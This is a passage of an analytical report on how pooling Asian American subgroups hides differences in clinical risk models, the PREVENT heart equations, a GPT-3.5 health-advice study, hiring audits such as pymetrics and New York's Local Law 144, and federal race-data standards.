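Outcome rates mattered much more. Across the 26 groups, their rank correlations with AUPRC and the two error rates ranged from 0.56 to 0.88. Brazilian patients, for example, were admitted to the hospital less often than other White patients, and the model missed a larger share of those who were admitted. AUROC didn't correlate with outcome rates in this way but still varied within some of the broad groups, so outcome rates can't fully explain the differences in performance.

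The groups also arrived with different medical problems. Compared with other Asian patients, Indian patients more often had an underactive thyroid, Chinese patients kidney failure, and Korean patients a record of alcohol abuse.

Finally, the same fact about a patient could indicate different risks in different groups. To test this, Movva and colleagues compared a regression that gave every subgroup the same weights with one that gave each subgroup its own. Separate weights fit significantly better for admissions and critical outcomes. When they tested the facts one at a time for critical outcomes, nine had weights that varied among Asian subgroups, compared with two among White subgroups. The weight of the urgency rating that a nurse gives each patient on arrival varied among subgroups in three of the four broad groups.

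This last test is probably the weakest for Asian patients. If 6% of the 774 Korean visits had a critical outcome, the test has about 46 cases from which to estimate 64 separate weights. Tests like this one can find differences too easily with so few cases.

Hospital admission is also a problematic outcome to predict because it is a doctor's decision. *A Bayesian Model for Multi-stage Censoring* (2025) used data from the same hospital to estimate the risk of death at which doctors admitted patients. The estimated threshold was 0.8% for Asian patients and 0.3% for White patients. If these estimates are right, Asian patients had to be sicker to be admitted. A score that predicted admissions perfectly would reproduce the higher threshold and still be rated accurate on all four metrics.

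### The PREVENT equations in Southern California

Heart disease is a better test because whether someone had a heart attack is much less a matter of judgment. The American Heart Association introduced the PREVENT equations in 2023 to estimate a person's risk of cardiovascular disease. They are statistical formulas, not language models. The base version uses age, sex, cholesterol, blood pressure, kidney function, diabetes, smoking and medication. The full version can add two laboratory tests and a measure of neighborhood deprivation. Neither version uses race. Less than 3% of the people in the data behind the equations were Asian or Pacific Islander.

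*PREVENT Equation Performance in Asian and Native Hawaiian and Other Pacific Islander* (Au, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested the PREVENT equations on 542,848 members of Kaiser Permanente, a large health system. They were 30 to 79 years old in 2009 and had no history of heart disease or stroke. Over the next ten years, 4,135 of the 110,855 Asian members had a heart attack, a stroke or heart failure, or died of heart disease.

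The study measured two kinds of accuracy. The C index is the share of comparable pairs of people in which the equation gives the higher risk to the person who has the event first. Guessing would score 0.5, and a perfect ranking would score 1. To measure calibration, Au and colleagues divided the average predicted risk by the observed rate, so 1.18 means that predictions were 18% too high. These are the results, with 95% intervals in parentheses:

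| Group | Events per 1,000 person-years | C index, base | Calibration, base | Calibration, full |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 5.22 | 0.764 (0.761–0.767) | 0.84 (0.83–0.85) | 0.63 (0.62–0.64) |
| All Asian | 3.73 | 0.773 (0.765–0.779) | 1.18 (1.14–1.21) | 0.96 (0.93–0.98) |
| Chinese | 2.60 | 0.806 (0.787–0.826) | 1.29 (1.19–1.40) | 0.99 (0.91–1.07) |
| Filipino | 4.09 | 0.760 (0.746–0.773) | 1.06 (1.02–1.11) | 0.91 (0.88–0.96) |
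| Japanese | 3.06 | 0.757 (0.727–0.786) | 1.23 (1.12–1.37) | 0.98 (0.89–1.09) |
| Korean | 2.55 | 0.748 (0.714–0.783) | 1.39 (1.24–1.56) | 1.07 (0.96–1.20) |
| South Asian | 3.47 | 0.761 (0.732–0.791) | 1.08 (0.97–1.18) | 0.84 (0.76–0.93) |
| Vietnamese | 2.79 | 0.738 (0.701–0.774) | 1.23 (1.08–1.38) | 0.97 (0.85–1.09) |
| Other Southeast Asian | 3.44 | 0.755 (0.721–0.790) | 1.04 (0.91–1.19) | 0.83 (0.72–0.95) |

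(The event rates adjust for age and sex. About a quarter of the Asian members had no recorded ethnicity and appear only in the pooled row.)

Overall, the equations ranked Asian members by risk slightly more accurately than White members. Among the seven subgroups, the C index was highest for Chinese members and lowest for Vietnamese members. Kaiser Permanente's public summary, *Study evaluates heart disease risk prediction across Asian ethnicities*, describes "substantial variation" in how well the equations predicted risk, while the paper calls the differences in the C index modest.

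The paper's wording is closer to the data, which show that the equation ranks Chinese members unusually well but not that it ranks Vietnamese members unusually badly. The 0.068 gap between the two groups is probably real, since a rough calculation suggests it would remain significant after correction for all 21 pairs of subgroups. But the values for the six subgroups other than Chinese, including Vietnamese, are all between 0.738 and 0.761, which is no more variation than chance would produce. Only the Chinese result differs significantly from the White one.

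Calibration varied more. The base equation's predictions were 39% too high for Korean members but only 4% too high for the "other Southeast Asian" group. Predictions were furthest off in the subgroups with the least disease, such as Korean and Chinese members, and closest in the three subgroups with the most. The equation seems to account for only part of the real difference in risk between these groups.

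The full equation is the clearest example of how pooling groups can hide errors. Its predictions were 4% too low for Asian members as a whole, but 16% too low for South Asian members and 17% too low for other Southeast Asians. Missing data may have contributed to these errors, because 70% of Asian members had no result for one of the added laboratory tests and 78% had none for the other.

### A second test in Northern California

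Yan, Bacong and colleagues (2025), in *Performance of the American Heart Association’s PREVENT Equations*, had already tested the equations at Sutter Health, another Californian health system. They concluded that PREVENT predicted events accurately across diverse Asian and Hispanic populations. Of their 361,778 patients, 81,424 were Asian:

| Group | Events | C index | Calibration slope |
|---|---|---|---|
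| White | 15,274 | 0.79 (0.78–0.80) | 1.18 (1.11–1.25) |
| All Asian | 2,606 | 0.83 (0.82–0.84) | 0.84 (0.78–0.90) |
| Indian | 579 | 0.85 (0.83–0.87) | 0.99 (0.90–1.08) |
| Chinese | 729 | 0.83 (0.82–0.84) | 0.73 (0.67–0.80) |
| Vietnamese | 69 | 0.83 (0.78–0.88) | 0.86 (0.78–0.95) |
| Korean | 71 | 0.82 (0.76–0.87) | 0.79 (0.64–0.93) |
| Filipino | 531 | 0.79 (0.77–0.81) | 0.77 (0.72–0.82) |
| Japanese | 234 | 0.79 (0.76–0.82) | 0.85 (0.76–0.94) |

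The two studies' results differ less than their conclusions. At Sutter, the gap between the highest and lowest subgroup C index was 0.06, almost as large as at Kaiser. Yan and colleagues considered this difference small, while Au and colleagues thought their results showed a need for tailored equations.

The main difference between the Kaiser and Sutter results is which groups the score predicts well for. Vietnamese patients had the lowest C index at Kaiser but one of the higher ones at Sutter, and the two intervals don't overlap, though the Sutter estimate comes from only 69 events. The C index was also higher at Sutter for every group, including White patients, so part of the difference for Vietnamese patients is not specific to them.

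Differences in method could explain some of this. Au and colleagues relied on hospital diagnoses and death records, while Yan and colleagues also counted diagnoses from outpatient visits. About 30% of the Kaiser members had no record of whether they smoked, and Au and colleagues treated them all as nonsmokers, which would make the equation's rankings less accurate. Yan and colleagues excluded patients with missing data, which removed 45% of those otherwise eligible. The groups don't match exactly either. Kaiser's South Asian group included Pakistani and Bangladeshi members and averaged 51 years old, while Sutter's Indian patients averaged 43.

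The calibration figures measure different things, which is the main reason they look contradictory. Yan and colleagues' slope measures how much observed risk rises when predicted risk rises by one point. If three groups of patients have predicted risks of 3%, 6% and 9% and real risks of 2%, 5% and 8%, the slope is a perfect 1, but the average prediction is 20% too high. The results for Indian patients were roughly like this. Their slope was 0.99, the best of any Asian subgroup, but Yan and colleagues also report that average predictions were at least 23% too high in every Asian subgroup.

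For Chinese patients, the predictions were 54% too high, compared with 29% at Kaiser. Most of this gap may come from the length of follow-up. The equation predicts risk over ten years, but Yan and colleagues seem to have compared it with the share of patients who had an event during follow-up, which averaged 8.4 years for Chinese patients. Scaling the observed rate up to ten years would reduce the overestimate from 54% to about 29%, the same as at Kaiser. (The match is partly luck, since the same adjustment for Japanese patients gives 9%, compared with 23% at Kaiser.)

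Both studies indicate that PREVENT overestimates risk for Chinese Americans, but neither reliably ranks the Asian subgroups by C index.

### What the errors mean for treatment

Doctors use these scores to decide whom to treat. A 2025 US guideline recommends starting medication in adults with moderately raised blood pressure if their PREVENT score is at least 7.5%, according to *Associations of the PREVENT Score with coronary artery and thoracic aortic calcification* (Manghis, Chang and colleagues, 2026). If the average errors at Kaiser applied at this threshold, a base score of 7.5% would mean a real risk of about 5.4% for a Korean member, 7.1% for a Filipino member and 8.9% for a White member.

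A score that overestimates risk on average can still miss cases. Manghis and colleagues scanned the arteries of South Asian Americans and compared the results with a PREVENT score for heart attack and stroke. Among those with substantial calcium in the arteries of the heart, 52% of women and 18% of men had a predicted ten-year risk below 5%. Calcium is a sign of disease rather than a heart attack, so this doesn't prove that the scores were wrong, but it is a reason to be careful about lowering them.

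The simplest correction would be to divide each group's predictions by its calibration ratio. This would fix the average but leave the group's C index unchanged, because everyone in the group would keep the same rank. The correction could also fail in a new population. *Validation and Recalibration of PCE, China-PAR, and PREVENT Models* tested the equation for heart attack and stroke in China, where it underestimated men's risk and was accurate for women. At Kaiser, the same type of prediction was 49% too high for Chinese Americans. Lowering predictions for everyone of Chinese ancestry would therefore make them less accurate for men in China.

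A single correction for all Asian patients has similar problems. *Disentangling Proxies of Demographic Adjustments in Clinical Equations* (2025) tested race adjustments in formulas that predict healthy lung function. Adding race to a formula based on height cut the average error for Asian people by 48% in British data but raised it by 2% in American data, possibly because "Asian" in Britain usually means South Asian, while the American category is much broader.

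Yan and colleagues compared Filipino and Mexican patients, who were similar in age, weight, cholesterol, blood pressure and diabetes. PREVENT overestimated risk for the Filipino patients but was accurate for the Mexican patients. The two groups must differ in something the equation doesn't include, but the comparison doesn't show whether that is diet, income, access to care or something else.

### Asking a language model about health risks

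People also ask chatbots about their health, and a chatbot might give a Hmong user advice that fits Asian Americans in general. Balasuriya Mudiyanselage, Jayprakash and colleagues (2025), in *Disaggregated Health Data in LLMs*, tested this with GPT-3.5, which OpenAI has long since replaced. They asked it to list important health issues for a member of each of 21 Asian groups and for an Asian American with no stated group, and collected 1,000 answers for each.

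A program then extracted the condition at the start of each numbered item. Three people merged different names for the same condition, and the researchers ranked the conditions by how often they appeared. To compare each group's ranking with the general Asian American one, they used Kendall's tau:

$$\tau = \frac{n_c - n_d}{n(n-1)/2}$$

Here $n$ is the number of conditions, $n_c$ is the number of pairs of conditions that appear in the same order in both rankings, and $n_d$ is the number in the opposite order. Identical rankings give 1, and unrelated ones give about 0. The table shows some of the results, with "n.s." for differences that were not statistically significant:

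| Group | Kendall's tau | Words per answer, compared with "Asian American" | Conditions per answer, compared with "Asian American" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese | 0.77 | −3 (n.s.) | +0.1 (n.s.) |
| Korean | 0.64 | −6 (n.s.) | −0.5 |
| Vietnamese | 0.48 | −19 | −0.6 |
| Filipino | 0.44 | +17 | +0.3 |
| Hmong | 0.38 | −8 (n.s.) | −0.6 |
| Indian | 0.22 | +35 | +1.2 |

GPT-3.5's answers for "Asian American" were most like its answers for Chinese and Taiwanese Americans. This fits the suggestion that Americans tend to picture East Asians when they hear "Asian", which the model could have learned from their writing. Indian and Chinese Americans do have different health risks, so their lists should differ, and a low tau between them isn't a fault in itself.

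To check accuracy, the researchers had Google's Gemini model search for evidence that each condition was more common in the group, and people reviewed the sources. GPT-3.5 correctly mentioned trauma for several refugee groups, including Cambodian and Hmong Americans, and gallbladder disease for Indian Americans. But on average, 63% of a group's conditions were also on the general Asian American list. (The published count for Vietnamese Americans must contain an error, since it has more shared conditions than conditions, but leaving it out barely changes the average.)

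The researchers also looked for known cancer risks that the lists left out. The most serious omission was cervical cancer among Hmong women, whose rate in California was 36.6 per 100,000, compared with 11.8 for Asian and Pacific Islander women overall and 8.0 for White women. A Hmong woman who relied on such a list might not learn that screening was especially important for her. The lists also left out stomach cancer for Korean and Japanese Americans.

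The method may exaggerate these omissions. The program extracted only the start of each item, so an item headed "Cancer" that went on to discuss cervical cancer would count only as "cancer". The prompt also didn't identify the user as a woman. A better test would ask about a specific patient and check whether the model recommended the right screening.

### Different disease rates and different accuracy

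A difference in predictions between subgroups can be correct if it matches a difference in disease. *Prediction with Differential Covariate Classification* (2025) reports that 11.2% of Indian adults in US survey data had diabetes, compared with 8.4% of adults in the smaller Asian groups. A model that gave both groups the same average risk would be wrong about at least one of them. Filipino members at Kaiser had 60% more cardiovascular events than Korean members of the same age and sex, so an accurate equation should give Filipino members higher scores.

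Error rates are harder to interpret because they can differ even when every prediction is correct. Suppose that every patient's real risk is either 5% or 20%, that a score predicts it exactly, and that doctors flag everyone at 20%. Two groups of 1,000 patients differ only in how many are at high risk:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Patients at 20% risk | 200 | 500 |
| Patients who have the outcome | 80 | 125 |
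| False negative rate | 50% | 20% |
| False positive rate | 17% | 46% |
| AUROC | 0.66 | 0.67 |

The score misses half of the cases in group A and a fifth of those in group B, although it is perfectly calibrated for both. Retraining it without new information about the patients couldn't make its predictions more accurate. Using a lower cutoff for group A would reduce false negatives in that group, but doctors would then treat some people in group A while leaving people with the same risk in group B untreated.

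Of the six significant Boston results for Asian subgroups, five involved AUPRC or one of the error rates, which all tend to change with the outcome rate. These five could come partly from real differences in how often patients needed care. Movva and colleagues also measured calibration directly and found at least one detailed group with a significantly different calibration error in 8 of 12 combinations of broad group and outcome, which is better evidence of mistaken predictions. The full PREVENT equation also made mistaken predictions for South Asian members, whose predicted risk was lower than the rate at which they fell ill.

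Even calibration depends on accurate records of who became ill. If a health system missed a fifth of the heart attacks in one group, perhaps because its members went to other hospitals, a perfectly accurate score would appear 25% too high for them. Lowering the score to match the records would then deny treatment to people who needed it. Evaluators should therefore check whether the health system records illness equally well for each subgroup before they adjust the score.

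## Race categories in hiring audits, law and data collection

The Boston hospital could separate its Asian patients into groups because they could describe themselves as Chinese or Korean on its registration form. US job applicants seldom get that choice. Employers usually ask about race using the categories on one federal form, which has a single box for everyone of Asian origin, so an audit of their hiring pools all Asian applicants by default.

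### The EEO-1 form

The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces federal law against discrimination at work, introduced the EEO-1 form in 1966. Private companies with at least 100 employees and federal contractors with at least 50 must file it every year. They report their workers' sex, race and ethnicity for each of ten broad job categories (Greene, 2026, *Trump Administration Moves to Stop Collecting Demographic Data on U.S. Workers*). "Asian" is one of the form's seven racial and ethnic categories.

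In a July proposal to abolish the EEO-1 form, the EEOC (2026) included a history of its race categories. The first version listed four minority groups, including "Oriental", but none covered people with origins in Southeast Asia or the Indian subcontinent. In 1973 and 1974, the instructions for two related forms counted those people as White. By 1978, the EEO-1 instructions had put Southeast Asians in "Asian or Pacific Islander", and the federal definition of that category also covered people with origins in the Indian subcontinent.

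At first, employers decided each worker's race by looking, and the EEOC discouraged them from asking. Since 2005, the agency has preferred that workers report their own race. The change probably matters most for groups such as Filipinos, because observers often disagree about how to classify them.

The EEO-1 report counts employees, not applicants, so it can't show whom a company rejected. It affects audits indirectly, because companies tend to collect applicants' race in the report's categories.

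### The four-fifths rule and New York's Local Law 144

The four-fifths rule comes from the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which the EEOC and three other federal agencies adopted in 1978. Under the Guidelines, agencies generally treat a ratio below four-fifths as evidence of adverse impact, meaning that a hiring procedure puts one group at a substantial disadvantage. Employers have to keep records for a short list of racial and ethnic groups, which counts Asians and Pacific Islanders as one group.

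Employers only need to check groups that make up at least 2% of the local labor force or of their own relevant workforce. Chinese Americans, the largest Asian national group, are about 1.7% of the US population. So even if the Guidelines listed nationalities, many employers wouldn't have to check any Asian ones.

A low ratio doesn't prove that an employer broke the law. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, the main federal law on job discrimination, allows claims of disparate impact, which don't require proof that the employer meant to discriminate. Such a claim has three steps:

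1. The applicant shows that a particular practice causes a disparity.
2. The employer can answer that the practice is related to the job and consistent with business necessity.
3. The applicant can still win by showing that the employer refused to adopt an equally effective practice with less impact.

New York City's Local Law 144, passed in 2021, applies the same arithmetic to automated hiring tools. An employer can't use such a tool unless an independent auditor has tested it within the past year and the employer has published a summary of the results. The auditor calculates a selection rate and an impact ratio for each sex, each racial or ethnic category and each combination of the two. If the tool produces scores, the auditor uses the share of each category that scores above the median instead of a selection rate.

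The law sets no minimum ratio. An employer could publish a ratio of 0.6 and keep using the tool, though it might still face a discrimination claim. Many employers publish nothing, because the law gives them considerable discretion to decide that it doesn't cover them.

Local Law 144 takes its racial categories from EEO-1, so an audit has a row for Asian women but none for Filipino women. The law cites the federal regulation that requires the EEO-1 form, which is among those the EEOC wants to repeal. If that happens, the city may need to name its own categories, and it could then choose more detailed ones.

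### National origin as a separate protection

Title VII also formally protects subgroups separately, because it bans discrimination based on national origin as well as race. The Supreme Court held in 1973 that national origin means the country where a person was born or the country their ancestors came from. An employer that hires Indian applicants but rejects Korean applicants for being Korean is breaking the law, even if its overall selection rate for Asian applicants is high.

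Title VII's provision on disparate impact lists national origin as well as race, so a Filipino applicant could in principle challenge a screening tool that passes the four-fifths rule for Asians as a whole. The EEOC states in its instructions for the 2024 form that the form's categories "do not control who is protected" by Title VII.

National-origin protection fits some subgroups less well. "Southeast Asian" isn't a nationality, so a rejected applicant would probably have to claim discrimination as a Vietnamese or Cambodian American. The Hmong have no country of their own. EEOC guidelines from 1980 help because they also cover people with the cultural or linguistic characteristics of a national-origin group. But the EEOC plans to rescind those guidelines, according to Today's General Counsel's *EEOC Advances Employer-Friendly Regulatory Agenda Under New Majority*. The statute would still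 apply, and courts would have to decide how broadly.

The larger obstacle is that employers don't have to record applicants' national origin, so a Filipino applicant who suspects a pattern of discrimination usually has no selection rate for Filipinos to cite as evidence.

### The federal position on disparate impact in 2026

The federal government has largely stopped enforcing the law on disparate impact. An executive order in April 2025 directed agencies to give enforcement low priority. That September, the EEOC announced that it would end its investigations of disparate-impact complaints, according to a letter from Representative Bobby Scott, a Democrat, to the agency's chair.

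The Justice Department went further in June 2026, when its Office of Legal Counsel concluded in *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026) that the EEOC's guidelines, including the Uniform Guidelines, are unconstitutional. Its main argument is that employers who fear liability for unequal results will make decisions based on race to avoid it. For example, New Haven's fire department had to choose between promoting people based on an exam on which White firefighters had done better and throwing out the results because of the racial gap.

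The opinion limits disparate-impact claims to practices that suggest a significant likelihood of intentional discrimination. An employer would need to show only that the practice rationally serves a valid business purpose, and aptitude tests would count as job-related unless someone proved otherwise. An AI tool trained to recognize people who resemble a company's current staff would probably meet that standard easily.

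Former agency leaders counter that the Supreme Court has repeatedly treated the bans on intentional discrimination and on disparate impact as compatible, according to Husch Blackwell's *EEOC Rescinds 40-Year-Old Guidance*. They also object that the opinion relies heavily on a concurrence by Justice Antonin Scalia that no other justice joined.

The opinion guides federal agencies but doesn't bind courts. Congress wrote disparate impact into Title VII in 1991, and applicants can still sue under it.

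The federal government is also moving to withdraw the Uniform Guidelines. In July 2026 it removed them from the rules for its own hiring (Miller and McDonald, 2026, *Trump admin's push to scrap DEI in federal government takes landmark step*). By October the EEOC had submitted a plan to withdraw its part of them for White House review (Law360, *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*). The official agenda projected a final rule in November and an effective date in January 2027, the National Law Review reported, and the change wouldn't affect how other agencies interpret the Guidelines.

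Impact ratios will still have legal uses. The law firm Ogletree Deakins points out that adverse-impact analysis is a statistical method rather than a legal theory, and that lawyers can also use data to prove intentional discrimination. A large unexplained gap between Korean and Indian applicants could support such a claim.

The Justice Department's argument does raise a difficulty for splitting the Asian category. The department observes in its opinion that virtually every employment practice has an adverse impact on some protected group. The more groups an auditor tests, the more likely at least one is to show an adverse impact, partly by chance. Correcting for multiple comparisons limits the chance findings, but a finer split would also reveal real differences, and employers would still have to decide which of those to act on.

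### Four million applications screened by pymetrics

*Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) shows how much a pooled audit can miss. The paper studies pymetrics, a company that screens job applicants with online games meant to measure traits such as risk-taking and processing speed. The data cover 4.2 million applications from 3.4 million people to 1,746 positions at 156 employers between December 2018 and December 2022.

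For each client, pymetrics trained a model to distinguish the game results of at least 50 of the client's current employees from those of random people in the pymetrics database. The model gave every applicant a score between 0 and 1, and pymetrics recommended those who scored above 0.5. Positions received an average of 2,404 applications, so employers were unlikely to look at applicants who weren't recommended.

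Researchers at pymetrics had already checked the recommendations for bias by combining every position, and found nothing that would prompt legal scrutiny. Bommasani and colleagues got the same result when they pooled the data. They then tested each position separately, counting adverse impact only if the impact ratio was below 0.8 and the difference was statistically significant after a Benjamini–Hochberg correction:

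| Group | Recommended, all positions pooled | Pooled impact ratio | Positions with adverse impact on the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 58.3% | 1.00 | 0.5% |
| Hispanic | 56.8% | 0.97 | 0.8% |
| Asian | 53.3% | 0.91 | 5.3% |
| Black | 52.5% | 0.90 | 10.6% |

Asian applicants sent 14.7% of their applications, or about 115,000, to positions with adverse impact against them. About 18.5% of Asian applicants applied to at least one such position. Some accounts, including the researchers' own summary, Stanford HAI's *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection* (2026), describe the first figure as 15% of Asian applicants rather than of their applications.

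If pymetrics had recommended Asian applicants for those positions at the same rate as the most-recommended group, another 29,320 of their 115,000 applications would have gone forward, an average gap of about 25 percentage points. HR Dive noted that 29,320 was the largest shortfall of any group. The shortfall for Black applicants was smaller, at 11,513, only because far fewer of them applied. As a share of applications to those positions, it was slightly larger, at 29%.

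Pooling hid these gaps because in other positions Asian applicants fared about as well as everyone else, or better. Grouping the positions by occupation still hid most of the gaps. In computing and mathematical jobs, for example, the combined Asian ratio was 0.85, although about one position in nine had adverse impact. The combined Asian ratio fell below 0.8 only in architecture and engineering.

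None of the 36 management positions tested had adverse impact on Asian applicants, so this stage of hiring shows no sign of a bamboo ceiling. The result is little evidence about later stages, when people interview applicants and form impressions of who looks like a leader.

Bommasani and colleagues analyzed jobs separately but grouped all Asian applicants together. Their study demonstrates the danger of averaging across jobs, but it can't show whether the affected applicants were Chinese, Indian or Filipino, because pymetrics recorded a single Asian category. Where a position had a low ratio for Asian applicants, the screening might have excluded every subgroup equally or only one of them.

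The category also isn't limited to Asian Americans. London was the most common city in the data, and 6.6% of all applicants said they lived in India. If they all identified as Asian, they would make up about two-fifths of the Asian group. For a position that recruited internationally, a gap between Asian and White applicants could partly be a gap between people in India and people in Britain.

Splitting by subgroup as well would have been feasible for only some positions. The average position had about 450 applications from people who identified as Asian, or 75 for each of six equal subgroups. At these recommendation rates, an auditor would need at least 140 people in a subgroup to have an 80% chance of detecting a ratio of 0.8. But the 47 positions with adverse impact had about 2,450 Asian applications each, so splitting those by subgroup could have been informative.

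The study is also limited because about 60% of applicants didn't report their race. The researchers couldn't tell how well applicants would have done the job, so they don't claim that any employer acted illegally. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Largest study of AI hiring algorithms to date finds ‘clear racial disparities’* that the vendor's current owner, Harver, didn't respond to a request for comment.

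New York City's guidance on Local Law 144 lets a vendor give an auditor data from several employers, and its worked example seems to combine all of the data. The published audit of a tool with the pymetrics results could therefore show an Asian impact ratio of 0.91. Bommasani and colleagues recommend that auditors measure each position separately, which is how the federal guidelines were meant to work.

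### The 2024 federal race standard

Federal agencies collect data on race under Statistical Policy Directive 15, which the Office of Management and Budget (OMB) first issued in 1977. The 2024 revision would end the single Asian box on most federal forms. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Revisions to Statistical Policy Directive No. 15* (2026), the main changes are combining the questions on race and Hispanic origin, adding a Middle Eastern or North African category and making detailed categories the default.

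Under OMB (2024), a person who ticks "Asian" can also tick Chinese, Asian Indian, Filipino, Vietnamese, Korean or Japanese, or write in another group, such as Pakistani or Hmong. The six boxes match the six largest national groups, so about four-fifths of Asian Americans would have a box for their group. Cambodian, Thai and Burmese Americans would have to write in theirs. An agency can ask for an exemption from collecting this detail if it thinks the detail isn't worth the added burden or privacy risk.

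The directive applies to federal agencies, not private employers. It would affect hiring audits only if the EEOC changed its own forms to match.

In late 2026 the revision is officially in force but has had little practical effect. OMB (2025) confirmed that the new standards "continue to be in effect" while postponing two deadlines, and OMB (2026) then gave agencies, including the EEOC, until March 28, 2027 to submit plans for adopting them. The deadline for changing the forms themselves is now September 28, 2029, according to DCI Consulting's *Deadline for Federal Agencies to Adopt Changes to Race Categories Extended*. (The Congressional Research Service still gives the original date in March 2029.)

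The revision may never take full effect. In December 2025, a senior OMB official confirmed that the administration was reviewing it (New Hampshire Public Radio, 2025). The Census Bureau had planned to use the new questions in its 2027 American Community Survey, a large annual survey that supplies many of the figures on Asian national groups. In May 2026, the bureau went back to the 1997 standards, according to Talking Points Memo's *Census Bureau Quietly Scraps Plan for Improved Data Collection* (2026).

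The 1997 standards allow detailed data without requiring it, and the survey already asks about Asian nationalities, so those figures shouldn't disappear. But in September 2026 the journalist Hansi Lo Wang reported a later proposal to stop asking about race in the census altogether (*Trump officials propose sweeping changes to the census*, 2026).

### Estimating subgroups from names and addresses

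An auditor who has no subgroup data can estimate it. The usual method, Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding, combines what a person's surname and address each suggest. For subgroup $g$, surname $s$ and location $\ell$, Bayes' rule gives

$$\Pr(g \mid s, \ell) = \frac{\Pr(g \mid s)\,\Pr(\ell \mid g)}{\sum_h \Pr(h \mid s)\,\Pr(\ell \mid h)}$$

Here $\Pr(g \mid s)$ is the share of people with surname $s$ who belong to subgroup $g$, and $\Pr(\ell \mid g)$ is the share of subgroup $g$ that lives in location $\ell$. The sum covers every subgroup $h$ that the person might belong to.

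Take an Asian American applicant named Lee who lives in St. Paul, Minnesota, which has a large Hmong population. With invented figures and only three possible groups, the calculation is:

| Group | Share of Asian Americans named Lee | Share of the group living in St. Paul | Product | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese | 50% | 0.3% | 0.15% | 6% |
| Korean | 40% | 0.5% | 0.20% | 9% |
| Hmong | 10% | 20% | 2.00% | 85% |

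The surname alone suggests that the applicant is Chinese or Korean. Adding the address makes Hmong by far the most likely group. But if the applicant's first name is 30 times as common among Korean Americans as in the other two groups, the probability that the applicant is Korean rises to 74%.

The formula assumes that names and addresses are unrelated within a subgroup. This is only roughly true, because recent Korean immigrants are probably more likely than US-born Korean Americans both to use a Korean first name and to live in a Korean neighborhood.

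The surname shares are hard to obtain because the census surname file doesn't divide Asians by nationality. Evidence for Action's *Enabling disaggregation of Asian American subgroups* describes a dataset meant to fill this gap. It is based on the names of more than 300,000 people from six Asian countries, taken from Wikidata, the public database associated with Wikipedia. These yielded 25,876 first names and 18,703 surnames, which serve as proxies for the names of Asian Indian, Chinese, Filipino, Japanese, Korean and Vietnamese Americans.

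These counts, combined with public data on where each group lives, predicted subgroups better than older name lists "in key prediction settings". The older lists assign each name to one group, so they can't show that someone named Lee might be Chinese or Korean. The project's summary doesn't quantify the improvement, and being better than a fixed list is a fairly low standard for an audit that might be used to accuse an employer of discrimination.

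The way the dataset was built suggests where it will be weakest:

- **Groups outside the six.** About a fifth of Asian Americans belong to other groups. If the table above had no Hmong row, the applicant from St. Paul would come out as 57% Korean and 43% Chinese.
- **Filipino names.** Many are Spanish, so the method depends on knowing already that the person is Asian.
- **Rare surnames.** There are about 16 people per surname on average, and common surnames account for many of them. The estimates for rare surnames must often depend on one or two people.
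- **American names and spellings.** People who live in Asia seldom have first names like Kevin. Chinese names from the mainland use spellings such as Zhang, while many Chinese American families write Chang or Cheung.
- **Surnames from marriage or adoption.** A Korean adoptee named Olson won't look Korean to any name list.

Estimating applicants' groups from their names can mislead an auditor even when the probabilities are accurate. Suppose a tool selects 30% of group A and 20% of group B, the groups are the same size, and names identify everyone's group with 80% certainty. An auditor would naturally count each applicant as 0.8 of a person in the more likely group and 0.2 of a person in the other. The estimated selection rates are then 26.8% and 23.2%. The true impact ratio is 0.67, which fails the four-fifths rule, but the estimated ratio is 0.87, which passes.

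This happens because each estimate mixes in people from the other group. The auditor can correct for the mixing if the tool responds to something other than the name, such as game results. But if the tool responds only to how a name looks, as in a name-substitution test, the simple weighted rates are right, and the correction would exaggerate the gap. An auditor therefore has to know what the tool responds to before deciding whether to apply the correction.

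### The dispute over detailed data

Supporters of detailed data argue that a group gets no help if nobody counts it. *Unified in Our Diversity to Address Health Disparities* says that merging Asian American and Pacific Islander data makes these communities' health problems practically invisible to the government. Its main example is the Covid-19 pandemic, when separate figures showed large differences in hospitalization and deaths between subgroups.

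**Official categories and stereotyping.** The current EEOC majority believes the government shouldn't collect demographic data without a specific complaint. Its chair, Andrea Lucas, said the EEO-1 form "may promote racial stereotyping at work" and push employers to discriminate to balance their numbers (Olson and Savage, 2026, *US civil rights agency moves to end demographic data collection*). The commission voted 2–1 for the proposal to abolish the form but doesn't seem to have issued a final rule by early December 2026.

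One of the EEOC's objections, which an advocate of disaggregation might also raise, is that the form allows a comparison of Asian and White workers but not of "Koreans and Indians". The Supreme Court made a similar point in its 2023 decision against race-conscious admissions at Harvard, calling the Asian category overbroad because it did not account for whether South Asian or East Asian students were well represented.

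The Center for Renewing America, a conservative think tank, objects instead that the categories are too fine. It calls the 2024 standard "a more elaborate apparatus for classifying citizens by race" and argues that finer categories will generate more grievances and more programs to address them. Like the critics who find the categories too coarse, it concludes that the government should have fewer of them.

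Critics of the EEOC's proposal say the agency would lose a tool for finding unreported discrimination. Kalpana Kotagal, the commissioner who voted against it, said it would cripple the agency's ability to protect workers. The EEOC answers that it can still demand records when someone files a charge. But rejected applicants rarely know how anyone else fared, especially when software rejected them, so many would never have grounds to file a charge.

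The concern that official categories harden ethnic divisions is a better argument for letting people write in their own answers than for keeping a single Asian category. Most Asian adults already prefer to describe themselves by a specific ethnicity.

Splitting the Asian category into smaller groups makes individuals easier to identify. The EEO-1 form currently sorts employees into 140 cells, based on seven racial and ethnic categories, two sexes and ten kinds of job. Replacing the Asian category with the six national groups and an "other Asian" group would raise the number to 260. At a company with 100 employees, the cell for Korean women in sales might contain one person. Asian Americans also have a historical reason for concern. In 1942 the Census Bureau gave the army neighborhood-level counts of Japanese Americans, which helped it carry out the internment.

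*The association of medical mistrust, clinical trial knowledge*, a study of willingness to join health research, acknowledges that separate analyses carry a greater risk of identification but argues that they are more valid because they don't hide differences. An auditor can reduce the risk by suppressing small cells or combining several years of data, though neither measure would fully reassure someone who fears the government itself.

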